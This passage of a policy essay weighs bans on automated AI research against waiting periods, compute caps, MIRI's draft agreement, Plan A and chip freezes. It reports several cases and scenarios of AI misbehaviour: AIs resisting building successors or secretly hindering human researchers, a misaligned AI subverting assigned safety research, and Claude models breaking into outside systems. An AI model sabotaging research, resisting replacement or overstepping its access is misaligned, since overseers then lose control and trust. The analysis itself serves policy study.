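Giving the successor the same training goal would not solve this, because an AI often learns something slightly different from what its developers reward. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys, so it would consider a successor that cared only about chests a failure.

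Salib then ranks three abilities by difficulty. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI acquires these abilities in that order, it will understand the danger before it can build a better AI, and it will wait until it can align the result. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

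When a company runs the loop, the company rather than its AIs decides to build the next model. It divides the work into tasks and trains its AI systems to complete them. An AI can write a data filter without having any view about its successor. If a model refused, the company could retrain it or use another one. Salib acknowledges much of this. In a footnote, Salib writes that people might use narrow AI tools that lack awareness of their own goals to improve AI. Salib considers this a serious danger but places such tools outside the argument. Salib also accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves.

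AIs have shown little sign so far of reluctance to build other AIs. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it, and the AI did both readily. This is weak evidence, since such a small model was no threat to the AI that built it.

Even if Salib is right, a reluctant AI would not be very reassuring. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly hinder human researchers to keep them from building a stronger rival, and a company in that position would already have lost some control. Salib also argues that alignment is about as hard for AIs as it is for people. If so, companies can't rely on AIs to solve it for them.

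### What safety research would lose

Others are more hopeful about automated researchers and worry that a ban would stop them from doing safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers looked for ways to train known faults out of other models. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, so an automated researcher could try hundreds of methods. Human suggestions about which direction to take did not improve the results.

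Together with the Anthropic project in which Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap, this is good evidence that AI can do safety research when the problem is well defined and easy to score. Harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. The AI's speed would help much less in studying those faults. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could slow down or subvert the safety research a company assigns it.

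Some people in and around AI companies hope to automate alignment research completely. Conitzer objects that building the AI that takes over this research would then be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right without understanding what could go wrong later. Automating alignment research may be better than nothing if automated AI research starts anyway, but Conitzer calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while systems that are strong enough may be too dangerous to use.

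AI help with oversight is harder to give up. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out, which would have taken people more than 700 working years at ten minutes each. An assistance ban that covered this kind of review would leave nearly all the records unread. A delegation ban could exempt oversight and safety research, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better AI researcher.

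### Time, understanding and visible chips

The slower route has three possible advantages over the automated one. The best supported is that it allows more time to discover problems between generations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered this in August. By then, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had done similar things. If a new generation had appeared every three weeks, about ten would have appeared between the break-in and its discovery.

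Companies have also used time to repair faults. In a simulation of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far that improvement carries over to real situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose failures became apparent only when staff used it for long tasks. The company paused access and added tests and monitoring before restoring limited use. These cases don't show how many years researchers would need to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might not be enough.

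The argument that human-led research preserves understanding is weaker. People who do their own research know why they changed a training recipe, which experiments failed and what they left untested, and an inspector can ask them. This knowledge is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't explain how the resulting model will behave. Anthropic's staff went back through models and training data as far as the Claude 4 series and could not find a definite cause for the biased reasoning in the incidents. The claim that automation would destroy people's knowledge of how a model was made is also mostly an inference from the volume of work and from people's habit of trusting machines that usually get things right.

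Chips give outsiders a temporary advantage. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are expensive, specialised and made through a concentrated supply chain, and that frontier training takes thousands of them. A government can therefore see much of the human-led route coming. Automated research, however, can speed up on chips a company already owns, and Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might not notice.

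However, observers can't tell from a new data centre whether its owner will use it to serve customers or to train a dangerous model, and the same build-up creates the compute overhang. Algorithmic progress also reduces this advantage. At the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 five years from now.

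## What rival policy plans add to a ban

Most people who have worked out in detail how to delay superintelligence would limit chips, training runs or human work on algorithms as well as automated research. Their choices show what they expect a ban alone to miss. The plans are evidence of informed opinion rather than of how AI will develop. That opinion also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of plans suggests, because the AI Futures Project wrote several of them and built the model behind most of the estimates.

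The mildest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes speed limits on self-improvement, chiefly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues, November 2025) would cap training runs and restrict human research. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A (July 2026), the US and China would hold back new algorithms but keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* suggests roughly the reverse, a freeze on chips while software improves slowly.

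| Plan | Research done by AI | Research compute | Training compute | Human research on algorithms | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation ban | mostly forbidden | open | open | open | open |
| Waiting period | off limits to each new model at first | open | open | open | open |
| Compute cap | open | capped | capped | open | open |
| Draft agreement | forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence | monitored | capped | forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence | tracked |
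| Plan A | controlled | monitored | grows under a ceiling on capability | public, with limits on using the results | tracked, keeps growing |
| Chip freeze | slowed | frozen | frozen | slowed | halted |

### Waiting before a new model joins the research

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In a passage that Lifland quotes at length, Amodei describes a spectrum from the routine AI help companies have used for years to "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks full RSI may soon be possible and that no company should do it. To set a limit between these extremes, Amodei would bar each significantly stronger model from work on future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and let a qualified agency extend that period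 substantially.

After the 90-day wait, the company could delegate all of its research to the model. The wait works like a delegation ban that expires separately for each model, and it doesn't require a human in the loop afterwards. Amodei's other proposals, such as mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside companies, would still apply.

A small model shows what such a wait can do. Let x be how good a company's newest AI is at research, and suppose that AI does all the work. If the company has to use a model that finished training τ days ago, then

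dx/dt = k × x(t − τ),

where k is the strength of the feedback. Growth settles at a rate λ that satisfies λ = k × e^(−λτ). The table gives the time x takes to double, in days.

| No wait | 14 days | 60 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99 | 125 | 215 |
| 30 | 39 | 60 | 129 |
| 10 | 17 | 34 | 87 |

A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by about 40 percent in the slowest of these loops and more than triples it in the fastest, which is the scenario people fear most. But x still grows exponentially in every cell of the table, and the wait would hardly be noticeable in a loop as slow as that of 2026.

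In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that a waiting period would not provide that much time. Their result is close to Lifland's estimate of a 3.5 to 5 month delay for an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, but both results come from the same group's model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

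Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares this to a car that slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when it ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of the loop from a dangerous system, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Because the rest of the company's research continued in the meantime, Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though that may be a slight underestimate.

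Lifland likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed, as one option, letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the automated research loop and delay the point at which an AI doing research is capable enough to sabotage that research or shape the next model's goals.

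*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a company from using a new model for anything except safety tests for at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, while letting it continue training the model. If training had to stop too, the company would build up unused algorithms and have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

These details reflect a disagreement about how much time people need. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the US could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. On this view, a waiting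 period is useful practice for a much larger slowdown.

### Capping research compute

A cap on research compute limits how much research anyone can do, human or AI, whereas a wait restricts which AI systems may do research. The cap limits some human-led scaling, which none of the three strengths of ban does. Enforcing it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI assisted with an experiment or ran it.

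Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it is used for anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. That includes running experiments, producing or filtering training data, training better models and running AI assistants for any of this work. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute this way and 19 percent to serve customers, and 2 percentage points of the customer share also feed back into training. After the reallocation, capabilities work gets about 20 percent and customers get 51 percent. The company doesn't have to switch off any chips, and it can earn money from most of the chips it moves out of capabilities work.

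They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company whose chip shortage leaves it with a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training takes about six times as long to get through the intelligence explosion. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times as long.

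The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software makes up for some of the missing chips. Capability grows at the rate T × S / E, where T is the compute the company can spend on training each year, S is its software efficiency and E is the effective compute that has gone into its best model. A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces that rate tenfold. But the company keeps its best model and its software goes on improving, so the rate partly recovers. From then on, the company has better software at any given level of capability than it would have had without the cut, but it uses up the easier software improvements sooner.

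As in METR's simpler model, let software efficiency grow in proportion to C^ζ × S^(−β), where C is research compute and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. Once the rate has settled, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of

10^((ζ + β) / (1 + β)).

If improvements never get harder (β = 0), the slowdown factor is 10^ζ, which reflects only the loss of research. If they get harder very quickly, the factor approaches 10. With illustrative values of β = 1 and ζ = 0.55, it is about 6. The formula assumes that the effect of compute on research stays the same over a tenfold range, which nobody has tested. In simulations, cuts made two years before AI automates coding, when people still do more of the work, slow progress by a factor of about five.

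Larsen and Dean's cap would cut the share of compute used for capabilities from 66 percent to 15 percent, a 4.4-fold reduction. With the same illustrative values, progress would be about 3.2 times slower, so six months of research would take nineteen. That thirteen-month delay is close to their estimate of one year.

A weakness of capping the *share* of compute used for research is that the permitted amount grows with the total. If a company's compute grows three- to fourfold a year, the rate at which spending at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing in late 2026, then 15 percent of its compute after 13 to 16 months will equal 66 percent of what it had at the start. The cap still keeps the company's research compute well below what it would otherwise have been. But to hold it at a fixed level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

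Lifland and colleagues suggest a tighter version. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. By the formula, progress would be about seven times slower. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions, so any company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving that work to competitors. The regulator would also measure what the models can do and adjust the percentages. The simplest option on their list is a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on customers.

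Capping research compute may make better use of the available time than pausing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours layered caps, with a tax on deploying more capable systems, because pauses "do not maximize the time" in the critical windows of capability. A year with AI that is strong enough to show the real problems but still weak enough to control is probably more useful than a year before such AI exists. This argument assumes that people can recognise the window when it comes, which MIRI doubts.

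### Restricting human research

Scher and colleagues would bring about the long halt they want by forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller runs freely. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

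The limit is this strict because nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Even a strict limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly as much computation as the limit allows, so a developer with an algorithm as efficient as human learning could train something close to a human mind within the limit.

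Even ordinary algorithmic progress would weaken the agreement's limit on training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* infers from two families of models that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to Grok 4's after about five years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it would take less than three. Progress would be slower in practice because many algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs than the agreement allows, but even slower progress is a problem for a halt that may have to last decades.

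For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. Their draft agreement would prohibit work, by people or AIs, that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. The ban on automated AI research is therefore one part of a wider prohibition. The agreement needs the limit on training to stop companies from building larger models with existing algorithms, and the limits on research to stop them from learning to get more from the training that is still legal.

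Scher and colleagues also think a halt would fail without global participation. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped without making other countries stop, the next developer would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years, though it is unclear how much longer it would need to reach superintelligence.

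They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and an authority with such powers could abuse them. A further objection to the research restrictions is that scientists who cannot discuss how advanced AI works will find it harder to tell the public whether it is safe, or whether the halt should continue. Secrecy would also mean that governments would know about any dangerous algorithm their inspectors came across, while everyone else would not.

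Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that MIRI's draft agreement would be enough if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could make it less effective. They aimed to halt development before anyone built general AI that could automate AI research. Nine months later, Anthropic's AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Because the agreement would let people keep using existing models, it would now depend much more on its research restrictions than when MIRI wrote it.

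### Plan A and its ten-year delay

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's year-by-year scenario of what would happen if governments took its advice. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's members call this a recommendation rather than a prediction.

From about 2030, the governments nearly halt progress in AI software. Companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Most improvement comes from larger training runs in data centres that both countries inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the two governments jointly raising a ceiling on AI capability during the early 2030s. They stop in the mid-2030s, at the level of the best human experts. Billions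 of AI systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, once people are confident in the results, they give aligned AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards.

About half of the ten-year delay therefore comes from a slow climb to the level of top human experts, and the rest from a deliberate pause at that level. Limits on algorithms and the rising ceiling act together during the climb, so it's unclear how much of the delay comes from slower research alone, but it is at most five years. The second five years are a political choice, made when the AI systems are already good enough to take over AI research.

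Growth in computing power shows why Plan A needs the ceiling. According to a supplement that Forethought cites, the stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If a normal year of AI progress is a tenfold gain in effective compute, as in Forethought's simulation, that amounts to four years of normal progress in a decade without any new algorithms. No one knows whether four more years of progress would take top human-level AI to superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project doesn't rely on that being too little.

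Plan A also leaves a lot of research to AI. A delegation ban that made no exception for safety would forbid the plan's central step, in which AI systems far outnumbering human scientists try to solve alignment. Plan A rules out an uncontrolled intelligence explosion before 2040, but the last step to superintelligence still comes from AI improving AI.

The date itself is weak evidence of how long governments could hold superintelligence back. Astral Codex Ten writes that the explosion comes soon after the handover of power "just for narrative flow", and that if aligned AIs said they needed until 2100, people should give them until 2100. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, add that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The economy would still change quickly during a pause at that level. In the scenario, it grows by about 85 percent in one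 year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not planning a longer delay from the outset. Treaties decay over time. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, expired in 2026. The inspectors expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a government could secretly use the rest to reach an intelligence explosion, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model, and inspecting large data centres would not prevent that. On this account, even governments that control every route to superintelligence could delay it for decades rather than centuries.

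### The compute overhang

In Plan A the governments deliberately create an enormous compute overhang. Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder to study the fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, with a hundred times the compute, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A single large training run takes longer than that, so the exact times are doubtful, but people would clearly have far less chance to react.

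A simple ban would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose automated AI researchers would need twelve months to reach superintelligence with today's chips, and the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that each year of a ban makes a later intelligence explosion about 2.3 times as fast. If the ban ended after three years, the explosion would take one month. The ban would delay superintelligence by 25 months, from month 12 to month 37, but people would have one month to respond to the explosion instead of a year. Better algorithms from human researchers would shorten the explosion further.

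Whether that is a good trade depends on what people do with the 25 months and on how dangerous the explosion would have been without the ban. Forethought points out that if an explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. The overhang does the most harm if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because a ban followed by years of chip building could then cause one.

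Hardware is only part of the overhang in Plan A. A cheating company could also immediately adopt the improvements on the consortium's list of algorithms too dangerous to use. And as more companies and countries acquired enough chips and knowledge, more of them could start an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that anyone could detect cheating and respond within days, but its main worry is whether they would be willing to. Fear of losing its own data centres would discourage China from bombing American ones, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. An attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because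 a country that kept them could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, those would make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments first stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. Without a growing stock of chips, cheating on the deal would be less tempting, and AI progress would be less explosive if the deal broke down. This order has two serious drawbacks. A shortage of compute pushes developers away from very large models that reason in readable text and towards compact models whose reasoning people can't follow. Algorithms are also much easier to steal than data centres. Forethought suggests that developers could favour algorithms that work only at large scale, which a small secret project couldn't use.

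Forethought is unsure which order is safer, but argues mainly that starting with a chip freeze keeps more options open. Governments could still build more data centres later if the software route proved too dangerous, though that would take a while, whereas reversing a chip build-out would mean destroying hugely valuable property. That seems right, and it makes the chip freeze attractive even to someone who thinks the two routes are equally risky.

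The freeze is also close to the opposite of a ban on automated research. It would stop the growth in chips that all three bans allow, while people and AI systems slowly continued the software research that a ban is supposed to stop. A government could restrict both chips and automated research, but it would have to act before most of the chips exist, and developers were already building the data centres for the models of 2028.
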